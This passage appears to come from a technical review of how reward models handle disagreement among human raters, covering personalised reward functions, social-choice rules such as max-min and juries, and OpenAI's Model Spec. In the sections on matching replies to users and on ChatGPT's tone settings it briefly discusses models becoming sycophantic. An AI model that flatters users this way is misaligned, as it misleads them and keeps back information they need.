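In the promotion example, clustering would put the six raters who prefer W in one group and the four who prefer M in another, if all ten had labelled enough of the same items. Kappa computed from only five or ten shared items would mostly reflect chance.

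### Experts selected by demographics

Developers can also group raters by demographics. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model that contains several small networks called "experts". The input combines a summary of the text, an embedding for the rater, and embeddings for the rater's demographic groups. A selector scores the experts and passes the input to the two or three that score highest. The model then combines their outputs into one predicted rating.

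The loss is the squared error of that rating plus several penalties. Some discourage the selector from sending everything to the same expert and the experts from becoming alike. Another term depends on how differently groups, such as men and women, use the experts. Nobody assigns an expert to a group in advance, so any specialisation develops during training.

Xu and colleagues compared the model with five others by the average size of their errors. The model had the smallest average error on toxicity in every demographic group. The evidence from POPQUORN's politeness ratings is much weaker, because the model only tied with the best models when they grouped raters by gender or education.

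They also tested it on a dataset in which 589 people read excerpts from conversations about prostate cancer, imagined being the patient, and rated the doctor on nine qualities, including empathy. Agreement on empathy was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34. The model predicted a combined score for encouraging the patient to share opinions, being supportive, and giving clear information, rather than the empathy ratings themselves. On this score it beat the other models for every characteristic except gender, where it tied with the best. Raters tended to score all nine qualities alike, so the result may carry over to empathy, but nobody has tested that.

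None of the five competing models was the same network with the demographic information removed, so the advantage could come from that information, the rater embeddings or the arrangement of experts. For the doctor ratings, 87% of raters appeared in both the training and test data, so the model could have relied heavily on what it had learned about individual raters.

### Whether demographics help once a rater is known

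*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* makes the comparison that would distinguish these explanations. It added a layer for each demographic group to the design with one output per rater, between the encoder and the rater's output. A third version had the same extra layers but assigned raters to groups at random. If demographics carry useful information, the version with real groups should perform better than the one with random groups.

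The data were 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans, about 22 per person. These are the macro-F1 scores for gender:

| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

The real groups were never significantly better, whether the study grouped people by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. An earlier study of the same ratings found that demographics helped, but it compared its model with one that predicted aggregated labels. That comparison does not show what demographics add to a rater's own labels.

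A simple calculation shows why they may add so little. In the promotion example, four of the five younger raters and two of the five older ones prefer W to M. Suppose that each rater follows their general preference for comfort or practical help in 90% of comparisons, and that a new rater chooses practical help over comfort twice in a row.

| Choices of practical help so far | Chance that a younger rater generally prefers comfort | Chance that an older rater does |
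|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | 5% | 1% |

Each time a rater chooses practical help, the odds that they generally prefer comfort are divided by nine. Age changes the estimated probability of that preference by 40 percentage points before the first choice, but by only four after the second. Demographics would also lose value with real raters, but more slowly, because real judgements are noisier and vary more with the item.

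The newer results mostly fit this account. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics improved predictions for raters who had appeared in training, but much less than ID numbers did, and that adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For new raters, demographics gave no meaningful improvement over the text alone, which is more surprising because the model has no other information about those raters.

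Orlikowski and colleagues explain the difference by showing that demographics mainly helped with raters whose combination of characteristics was unique. For them, the combination works like an ID number. Such raters are common. Xu and colleagues count 177 different combinations of gender, race, age, education and occupation among the 262 people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN, which means at least 92 of them had a combination to themselves. (Orlikowski and colleagues left out occupation, so fewer people would have been unique in their version.)

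Sorensen and Choi also found that removing demographics made no significant difference on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, irony, it raised the error from 28.9% to 29.5%, a small but statistically significant effect. This may have happened because the prompt contained so few of each rater's labels. Their published example prompt also puts the rater's ID on the same line as the demographics, so the test may have removed both.

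Demographics may still help predict ratings in some cases. The toxicity data covered offensive language in general, and a rater's group membership might matter more for texts about that group. It could also matter more across countries, where knowledge of customs such as *taarof* differs widely. One LeWiDi team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its model the most, but for irony the model was still statistically tied with a baseline that always gives the same answer.

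### Imitating a group

A model that knows only a rater's age must predict the same response to a given item for all raters of that age. In the promotion example, it would predict comfort for every younger rater, including the one who prefers M. If developers used such predictions to choose replies, a young employee who wanted advice would keep getting sympathy because other young people like it.

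A language model told to imitate a group can also bring in ideas about the group from its earlier training. Xu and colleagues gave four models demographic descriptions, but no examples of the raters' answers, and asked them to rate texts as someone with those characteristics would. For politeness, the best model was off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every email the dataset's mean rating would have been off by 0.85. For the doctors' combined score, the figures were 0.99 and 0.87. For offensiveness, only one of the four models beat the mean, with an average error of 0.78 against 0.82.

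The prompts probably account for some of these errors. Those for the doctor ratings included an instruction to use the whole scale over many ratings, which pushes predictions away from the middle even if most raters stay there. The prompts also called for an explanation based on the rater's demographic perspective, and the sample answer for offensiveness called a comment offensive because it targeted "individuals of my demographic". Such instructions can lead a model to give a demographic reason even when the real person had none.

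Xu and colleagues warn that simulated ratings can reduce people to stereotyped group profiles, and that users may mistake a group's predicted average for the views of its individual members. They recommend using simulated ratings sparingly and never in place of ratings from a diverse set of people. Their results support this caution, since adding simulated ratings to the training data did not improve predictions of how people rated doctors.

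### Shared reward functions

Training a language model requires rewards for replies, and a separate reward model for each rater would need far more comparisons than most people will make. Low-rank reward modelling, or LoRe, uses a few reward functions that everybody shares and gives each rater a set of weights. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes the method. With two functions, a rater's reward for a reply is:

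reward = weight 1 × function 1 + weight 2 × function 2

The model takes a message, a reply and the rater's identity, and outputs one reward. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, except that each comparison uses the rewards computed for the rater who made it. Training adjusts the functions and all the raters' weights together. In the original version, each rater's weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

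Suppose one function measures comfort, the other measures practical help, and they score the promotion replies as follows. The last two columns give the rewards for a rater who weights comfort at 0.8 and practical help at 0.2, and for a rater with those weights swapped.

| Reply | Comfort | Practical help | Reward, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
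| M | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| P | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The first rater ranks the replies W, M, P, like the six, and the second ranks them M, P, W, like the four. So two sets of weights reproduce all ten rankings, which a single reward per reply could not do.

For a new rater, the developers keep the functions fixed and use logistic regression to estimate only the weights. Suppose the rater prefers M to W, W to P and M to P, a ranking that matches neither camp's. If c is the weight for comfort, the weight for practical help is 1 − c, and W's lead over P is 3c − 2(1 − c), or 5c − 2. The logistic function turns that lead into the probability that the rater chooses W over P. The other two comparisons work the same way.

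| Weight for comfort | M over W | W over P | M over P | All three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 73% | 28% |
| 0.66 | 50% | 79% | 79% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 88% | 83% | 29% |

The choices are most probable at a comfort weight of about 0.66. At that weight, M has a reward of 2.00, W 1.98 and P 0.68, which reproduces the new ranking. But three comparisons leave a lot of doubt about the weight. A weight of 0.8, the same as the six raters', explains the choices almost as well. On this evidence alone, a weight of 0.2 is less than half as probable as 0.66.

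M offers more comfort than P and equal practical help, so nearly everyone should prefer M, and the choice reveals little about a rater. Choosing between W and P is more informative because each reply is stronger on a different function.

Freedman cites research by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a user's weights. Freedman's own demonstration used simulated raters from different centuries, so it shows how the method works but not how well it fits living people.

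A developer may also be unable to tell what the learned functions measure, because training finds whatever functions best explain the comparisons. "Comfort" and "practical help" are names chosen for the example. No set of weights can represent a taste that the functions leave out. If a new rater mainly wants formal language and neither function responds to formality, more comparisons will not fix the model.

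### Rare preferences

Common preferences supply most of the comparisons, so they have the most influence on what a model shares between raters. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects personalised reward models, using two datasets they adapted so that some preferences were rare. In PersonalLLM, the rare group was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among the others. In DSP, they assigned each user one of five types of preference, three of which had 5% of users each.

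The table shows how often each model chose the reply that the user preferred.

| Reward model | PersonalLLM, rare | PersonalLLM, common | DSP, rare | DSP, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO, a personalised model | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF, with user embeddings | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Trained further on rare preferences only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
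| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

GPO was right about a third of the time for users with rare preferences, while guessing would be right half the time. It often gave these users the opposite of what they wanted, despite having information about them. User embeddings helped a lot but left a gap of 19 percentage points on PersonalLLM.

PAFO tries to help the rare groups without harming the common ones. Zhao and colleagues first train a reward model on everyone's comparisons, then make a copy for each rare group and train it further on that group's comparisons. These specialist models help train a single final model. For each comparison, one part of the loss rewards agreement with the user's choice, and the other rewards agreement with the probability that the relevant specialist gives to that choice. The final model receives a user embedding and some of the user's history, and it needs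 the group labels only during training.

The final model was more accurate than P-RLHF for both groups on both datasets, though for common preferences on DSP the gain was only 0.3 points. For rare preferences, it recovered 29% to 37% of the specialists' improvement. But the developers of a real system would first have to find out which preferences are rare. The four raters who dislike W might not share any recorded characteristic, and clustering could find them only if they had labelled enough of the same items.

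### New raters and privacy

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is a new rater, because very few users helped label its training data. LeWiDi did not test models on new raters, since every rater in its test data had also appeared in training. A model with one output per rater has no output for a newcomer. Xu and colleagues give all newcomers the same default embedding, so only their demographics distinguish them. Prompts that include a person's earlier answers and shared reward functions are better suited to new people, but both need some answers from each person. Without those answers, the model can do little better than predict what people in general would say. Developers must still decide separately how to turn conflicting predictions into one reply.

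Collecting those answers creates a record of a person's tastes, and removing names may not make it anonymous. The 589 people who rated doctors had 478 different combinations of recorded characteristics, so at least 367 had a combination nobody else shared. The characteristics included trust in doctors and whether people thought the medical system treated their ethnic group fairly. Somebody who knew enough about a rater with a unique combination could find that person's answers in the data.

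*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* used only characteristics that people had reported themselves, because inferring them would be sensitive. An individual-rater model is designed to infer opinions in a similar way, by predicting a person's answers to questions they were never asked. Developers can reduce the privacy risk by leaving out demographics, which seldom help once the model has a few of a rater's own labels. They can also delete those labels after estimating the reward weights. A comfort weight of 0.66 reveals less than a list of answers about a lost promotion, although a long enough list of weights could also identify a person.

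## Deciding whose judgement governs a reply

Even a model that predicted all ten raters perfectly would have to send a single reply to the employee who missed the promotion. An and Du explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that if developers don't choose a rule for combining the predictions, the training loss acts as the rule.

Rankings don't record how much a reply helps or hurts, so they are not enough for comparing such rules. Suppose the developers can give each reply a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is for each rater, which economists call a utility.

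| Reply | Each of the six | Each of the four | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| M | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| P | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 |

M has the highest average and the best result for the worse-off group. W would still beat M by six votes to four, because a vote doesn't account for the size of each person's loss. The six would lose only 0.2 each with M, while the four would lose 1.0 each with W.

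### The average and the worst-off group

If the model can write only W or P, choosing by the average gives W (0.60 against 0.42). Choosing the reply that is best for the worst-off group, a rule called max-min, gives P (0.3 against 0).

The case for the average is that it counts everybody's gains equally. If W is chosen over P, the six gain 4.2 points in total and the four lose 2.4. But the four get nothing in return, and they would lose again whenever somebody needed comfort or advice. For this reason, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) brought max-min into preference training in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They took it from an egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which says that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

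Under max-min, the size of the protected group makes no difference. If only one rater in a hundred disliked W, the rule would still select P, and 99 people would lose 0.7 each so that one person could gain 0.6. A defender can answer that protection should depend on how serious the loss is and how many people share it. For example, developers could reject any reply that scores below 0.2 for at least a tenth of raters, then choose the remaining reply with the highest average score. That rule selects P when four in ten raters dislike W, and W when one in a hundred does.

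Chakraborty and colleagues' method works like this:

1. Start with one reward model for each of a chosen number of groups.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, refit each model to its raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
3. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model's current replies the lowest average reward.
4. Train the language model to raise that group's reward, then return to the third step.

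The third step averages over many messages, so a group could still get poor replies about lost promotions if it got good replies on other subjects.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiments, GPT-4 imitated raters from pairs of groups with different tastes. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than chance. The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's, according to each group's taste. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the max-min model won 57% of comparisons judged by the second group's taste, while a model trained with a single reward and a ten-to-one majority won 45%. The two models did about equally well by the first group's taste.

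However, the max-min model appears to have learned from equal numbers of both groups, so it is fairer to compare it with a single-reward model that did the same. That model had a 53% win rate for the second group. With 50 test prompts per pair of groups, chance could explain the four-point gap.

Max-min also requires a common scale for different people's feelings. Adding 0.5 to all four raters' rewards would not change a Bradley–Terry model's predictions, but W would then score 0.5 for its worst-off group and P only 0.3, so max-min would switch from P to W. Such a shift would not change which reply has the higher average, but rescaling could. If the four raters' rewards doubled, P would overtake W, by 0.66 to 0.60. A wider spread of rewards need not mean stronger feelings. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it can mean that a person chooses more consistently, as Freedman notes. Neither rule should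 therefore use raw rewards, and it would be better to ask people directly how much a reply would hurt.

Max-min can also use a mix of replies, since a language model can vary what it writes. If the model wrote W 23% of the time and P 77%, both groups would average 0.46, which is better for the worse-off group than P every time. *MPO* (2025) connects max-min to ordinary averaging by expressing it as a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights set to make the best achievable total as low as possible. Here the smaller group gets more weight, with 54% for the four and 46% for the six.

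Supporters of majority rule can object that nobody gave the developers authority to weigh one person's feelings against another's. Counting each person once avoids those comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes this approach, training reward models that less often contradict either a unanimous preference or a consistent set of majority preferences. For the ten raters, those conditions rank W first, M second and P third. But counting votes also involves a judgement about intensity, because it treats a loss of 0.2 and a loss of 1.0 as the same. That is reasonable when developers know nothing about how strongly people feel, but it is hard to defend once four people have said that a reply is patronising.

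### Choosing a jury

Developers can instead choose the people first and let their predicted judgements decide. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach for classifying toxic comments, using 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. A developer fills a jury's twelve seats by naming either particular raters or characteristics such as gender and political affiliation. The system then draws raters who fit the seats, predicts how each would score a new comment, and averages the scores. It repeats this with other raters who fit and takes the result of the median jury. It also reports how often a jury with the same make-up would have decided differently.

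The seats can depend on the subject, so that a comment about women's rights goes to a jury with more women. The system can also search for a "counterfactual jury", which reverses the verdict with the fewest changes in seats. For example, a jury of ten with the same six-to-four split as the raters would pick W if it averaged utilities and chose only between W and P. Moving two seats from the first camp to the second would make it pick P. If M is also available, W wins only when the first camp holds at least nine seats.

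Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the results. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as large in these juries as among the raters behind the original data, who were 74% White, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. Using the juries instead of a standard classifier changed 14% of the classifications. But the standard classifier also predicted individual raters less accurately, with an error of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.61 for the jury system. Some of the 14% may therefore reflect better predictions rather than different jurors. A comparison with a jury that matched the original raters would separate the two effects.

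One worry is that whoever chooses the jurors can rig the verdict. Gordon and colleagues answer that ordinary training also has a jury, chosen through recruitment without anyone defending the choice. This is a good argument for making the jury's makeup explicit, but a weaker one for choosing jurors by demographics. POPQUORN's ratings showed that demographics explain little of how people judge politeness or offence, so a jury balanced by age, race and gender could still leave out people who find pure comfort patronising. Choosing jurors by their earlier answers would represent that view directly.

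Freedman's pipeline applies the idea to written replies. A language model drafts several candidates, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one to send. In the promotion example, W wins under any rule that always picks a reply ranked first by a majority, but the Borda count picks M.

Freedman tested four rules for picking a winning answer from the votes of simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The rules agreed for seven of the nine juries drawn from a single century, but for only one of the three mixed juries. Freedman infers that the rule may matter more when jurors are diverse, but the detailed results fit that idea poorly. The rankings of 20th-century jurors were almost unrelated (average correlations of 0.08 or 0.09), yet all four rules agreed on all three questions. Both single-century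 disagreements came from 21st-century juries, whose members' rankings were much more alike (0.40 and 0.49). The twelve simulated juries show that the choice of rule sometimes changes the winner, but they don't let us predict when it will.

Manners change over time, so Freedman also proposes replacing older jurors with newly recruited ones. If a population's values move by at most δ between rounds of recruitment, a jury drawn from the last ω rounds is out of date by at most (ω − 1) × δ / 2. Keeping jurors from more rounds makes the jury larger and less subject to chance, but also more out of date.

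### Experts and recipients

A jury for the promotion message could include crowd workers, people who have missed a promotion, and experts in supportive communication. In the earlier example, six of ten crowd workers preferred W, while seven of ten recipients preferred M. If these two groups each held half the seats, 45% of the votes would go to W and 55% to M.

Recipients have a special claim to judge a reply, because if it hurt them, an expert who says it didn't is wrong. However, they may not notice when a comforting reply misleads them, as with the assurance that the promotion "had nothing to do with you".

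A narrow veto for experts would meet this objection. They could reject replies that make unsupported claims or encourage harmful action. W and M would both remain, since neither contains anything false or dangerous. Recipients would choose among the remaining replies, and could say some weeks later whether the reply had helped. Experts should not be able to veto a reply because they dislike its style, since their taste would then govern everyone's conversations.

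People who neither rate nor receive the reply may also have a stake in it. A user's sister, for instance, is affected by how a model talks about a family quarrel. Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholders" for everyone a system affects, including the public, and argue that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development. They also want a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set those weights. Otherwise developers could invite broad participation and then decide alone to give it little weight.

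### Matching the reply to the user

The employee doesn't need a reply that suits all ten raters. If the six received W and the four received M, everyone would have a utility of 1.0, compared with an average of 0.88 when everyone receives M. That is the argument for matching, and its weakness is that the system has to guess who wants what. If p is the probability that a user shares the six raters' taste, the expected utilities are:

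W: p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

M: p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 1.0 = 1 − 0.2p

W is the better choice only if p is above 1 / 1.2, or about 83%. The threshold is high because a wrong W is five times as bad as an unnecessary M.

This calculation partly answers the objection that matching replies to users stereotypes them. In the example, 80% of the younger raters preferred W, which is not enough to justify sending W to someone just because they are young. A user's own choices are stronger evidence. If people follow their general preference in 90% of comparisons, as before, a single earlier choice of comfort over advice raises p from 60% to 93%. Developers can send M until they have such evidence, though predictions based on it may still be poor. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of equally good replies, only one of which met a particular user's needs, and found that leading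 models did poorly at identifying which one did.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, match by country instead. They start from a "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, and adapt it to the PRISM ratings from one of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They first drop most pairs on which the country's raters and the global model agree. They then give less weight to the remaining pairs where the disagreement is strong:

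weight = e^((global reward of the preferred reply − global reward of the rejected reply) / β), up to a maximum of 1

With β at 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.82 if the global model scores the country's preferred reply 0.2 points lower than the other. If the gap is 2 points, the weight is 0.14. The table shows how often each of four reward models picked the reply that a country's raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries.

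| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs where the country's raters contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| Ordinary further training on the country's ratings | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Further training only on pairs kept by the filter | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The full method gained 1.3 percentage points over ordinary further training. The method's best version gained less than 0.2 points with a larger and newer reward model, so the evidence that the method improves accuracy is weak.

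The last column is more relevant to whose judgement governs. In 72% of the pairs where Chilean raters contradicted the global model, the model tuned for Chile still picked the reply they had rejected. Oh and colleagues consider this restraint desirable because strong disagreements may come from errors or harmful preferences, but they may also come from firm local norms. Somebody who knows *taarof* and somebody who doesn't will disagree sharply about accepting a free taxi ride, and the model would learn least from such cases because of the weights. Oh and colleagues warn that people within a country differ and that their data is all in English, which excludes the language most people in Chile and Mexico use to be polite.

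Even accurate matching could turn into flattery, because a user who likes hearing that they did everything right would hear it more often. Defenders of matching can answer that developers should adapt only the manner of a reply and keep its claims fixed. W, M and P differ in manner but are all honest, so users can safely choose between them. Manner and claims are harder to separate when a reply leaves something out. If the employee has lost three promotions for the same fixable reason, a model that has this information and offers only comfort withholds something the employee needs.

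### Asking the user

Instead of guessing, the model could ask whether the employee wants advice or just to talk. If the answer is always accurate, asking raises the average from 0.88 to 1.0, so it is worthwhile when the nuisance of being asked subtracts less than 0.12. Asking helps more when no compromise reply is available. If the model can choose only between W and P, asking raises the average from 0.60 to 0.84, so a nuisance of up to 0.24 is acceptable.

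Asking people what they want respects their authority over their own feelings better than predicting it does. But someone in distress may not know what they want, and a list of options can seem cold. It helps if the model acknowledges the news before it asks, and doesn't ask when the message already contains the answer. For example, an employee who ends with "What should I say to my manager?" is asking for advice.

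Settings let users choose a tone once for many conversations. Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality*, reports that ChatGPT users can set warmth, enthusiasm and emoji to "More", "Less" or "Default", and can choose a base tone such as Professional, Candid or Quirky. OpenAI added these controls after complaints that some models were sycophantic and others cold. A general setting is imprecise, since a person who wants less warmth while fixing a spreadsheet may want more after a death in the family. Most people may also never change the settings, in which case OpenAI's default determines the tone of their replies.

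### Written rules and public consultation

A developer can also write rules for how the model should behave and let them override the ratings, in which case the wording of the rules can decide the outcome. A rule against unrequested advice would exclude M and P and leave the four raters with a utility of 0. A rule to acknowledge feelings and then offer help would select M.

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. Hard rules mostly concern serious harm, and users under 18 have additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate with teenagers. Tone is a default that context alone can change. For example, under OpenAI's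 *Model Spec* (2025), a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults, which only an explicit instruction can change. Matching requires a similar distinction between manner and claims.

OpenAI argues that more capable models will still need written rules, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs between values are right. Public rules also let people tell whether a model's annoying behaviour is intended or a fault. The main objection is that a company is writing rules of tact for over a billion people. Publishing the rules only partly answers this objection, because outsiders can criticise them but OpenAI makes the final decision.

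For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries each review between 5 and 20 prompts and rank four possible answers to each prompt. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested, but it worked only with preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants to future research.

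An average of 80% could hide a large dissatisfied group. If 60% of people agreed with the ranking 95% of the time and the other 40% agreed with it 57.5% of the time, the average would still be 80%. The prompts were about contested values, and the largest gaps concerned political, sexual and conspiratorial content, so the exercise provides little evidence about everyday manners. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and raises the possibility of several defaults that reflect different perspectives.

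The latest version of the Model Spec removes most of the detailed guidance on tone and style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the document around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these, care, includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms. The update also added a section on using conversations and memories to understand what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports from the change log that style should now depend more on users' preferences.

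On paper, this moves decisions about tone from written rules towards matching. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. An instruction to follow the relevant social norm also gives little help here, because the six and the four disagree about what the norm is.

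## Testing what the trained model has learned

To find out what a model learned from its raters, developers have to examine what it writes. In an ideal test, they would train identical models on different people's ratings and ask new people to judge the replies. Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings from their American and German survey, but they used a language model instead of new people to judge the results.

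### Changing the raters

Ali and colleagues used seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All were "uncensored" versions without the usual safety training, so they had plenty of room to improve. Two scored about 24% and 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing.

The researchers trained each model with DPO on pairs of replies. In some versions, the preferred reply was the one participants had rated as less toxic, and in others it was the one they had rated as more emotionally aware. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1 and marked each reply as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). The table shows average differences across the seven models.

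| Trained on ratings from | Compared with | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

A difference of 0.049 means GPT-4o-mini called about five more replies in every hundred emotionally aware. All three differences were statistically significant. None of these choices of rater significantly affected the other measure.

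In the survey, conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. This is possible because DPO trains a model on which of two replies got the higher rating, so how high a group rates overall has no direct effect. In all three comparisons, the stricter group's ratings produced the model with the better score. Stricter raters may have distinguished more carefully between bad replies, or GPT-4o-mini may score by similar standards.

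Another possibility is that the groups rated different texts. Each participant rated only five of the 1,761 items, so the 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings on each question. Ali and colleagues used equal numbers of ratings from each group. If they chose 690 ratings from White participants at random, only about a third of the items in one training set would also appear in the other. The models would have learned from mostly different texts as well as different people.

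Agreement among the seven models doesn't solve this problem, because all seven were trained on the same ratings. A useful control would be to divide the White participants at random into groups of 138 and train models on each group's ratings. If the results often differed by 0.05, race would not be needed to explain the difference between Black and White participants' ratings.

### Changing the rating scale

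Ali and colleagues merged the survey's five-point toxicity ratings into three points (disagree, neutral, agree) and then into two by dropping the neutral answers. They trained models on each version and compared them with the untrained models.

| Scale | Change in toxicity | Pairs of answers that differ, if all five answers are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 | 80% |
| Three points | −0.225 | 64% |
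| Two points | −0.198 | 32% |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point scale, a statistically significant advantage. (The paper calls its advantage over the three-point scale marginal but gives almost the same p-value for both, so one of these may be a mistake.)

The last column is a calculation, not a result from the experiment, showing how merging can turn preferences into ties, which provide no training signal for DPO. The longer scale may have done better because it left more usable pairs. That would be a good reason to collect detailed ratings, but it wouldn't show that people judge more accurately on a five-point form, since nobody in the survey used a shorter one.

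Merging can also change which manner wins. In the promotion example, six raters gave W a 5, M a 4 and P a 2, while the other four gave W a 2, M a 5 and P a 4. Suppose the developers count 4 and 5 as "good" and anything lower as "bad".

| Comparison | Votes from the five-point scores | Votes after merging |
|---|---|---|
| W against M | 6 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| W against P | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 |
| M against P | 10 to 0 | 6 to 0 |

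The six consider both W and M good, so the shorter scale no longer records this majority's preference for W. The four still prefer M, which now wins every comparison. But the shorter scale also shows that M is the only reply nobody considers bad.

### Changing how the ratings are combined

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity | Labels |
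|---|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater's label | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous items only | −0.039 | About 260 |

In one study, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous items. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and that majority votes and consensus filters weaken training by suppressing minority views.

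The amount of data could explain some of this. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many labels as keeping one per item, and the consensus filter removes about 85% of items. The number of training pairs matters more for DPO than the number of labels, but the paper doesn't report how many pairs each method produced. Ali and colleagues could have trained on equal numbers of pairs to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data.

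Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping every one, although it leaves only one label per item and hides who disagreed. So neither the number of labels nor the preservation of minority views can be the whole explanation.

Majority voting can fail to produce a majority when about three people rate each item on a five-point scale. If they answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", Ali and colleagues choose one of the three answers at random, whereas averaging them always gives "neutral". If all five answers were equally common, three raters would give three different answers 48% of the time. Many of the "majority" labels may therefore have come from one randomly chosen rater, which would explain why this method did little better than using one rater's label throughout. Taking the median answer would avoid most of these random choices and make the comparison fairer.

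Averaging also reduces the effect of careless ratings, so keeping and averaging every rating could do well even if all the participants had the same idea of toxicity and disagreed only by mistake. The experiment is good evidence against discarding ratings in this dataset, but weak evidence that the discarded ratings expressed minority norms.

The results for "every rating" and "five points" came from the same trained models. Ali and colleagues appear to have trained each model once under each condition, so an unusually successful set of training runs would have made both methods look better. Repeating the training would show how much the results vary by chance.

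### From toxicity to emotional awareness

The comparisons of rating scales and ways of combining ratings measured only toxicity, so how these choices affect empathy is unknown. People who disagree about whether comfort is patronising may still agree that an insult is toxic, so a method that removes insults well could do badly at choosing between W and M.

Another experiment suggests that the models learned little that was specific to empathy. The table compares models trained on different ratings with the untrained models.

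| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| Emotional awareness | About −0.146 | +0.083 |
| Both | −0.159 | +0.084 |

The gains in emotional awareness did not differ significantly. Training on toxicity ratings may have done almost as well because an uncensored model that stops insulting people also seems more considerate. A model that already writes politely would gain much less from that training.

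Ali and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to a prompt and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With both kinds of rating, GRPO reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. Ali and colleagues based the rewards on human ratings but don't explain how they assigned rewards to newly written replies, which nobody had rated. If these replies all received the rating stored for an older reply, none would be above average and the model would have nothing to learn from. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that DPO is the better method for training on ratings of tact.

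All of these results depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with it 85% of the time on average. Much of that agreement could be chance. If the experts and GPT-4o-mini each called 90% of replies emotionally aware, kappa would be only 0.17.

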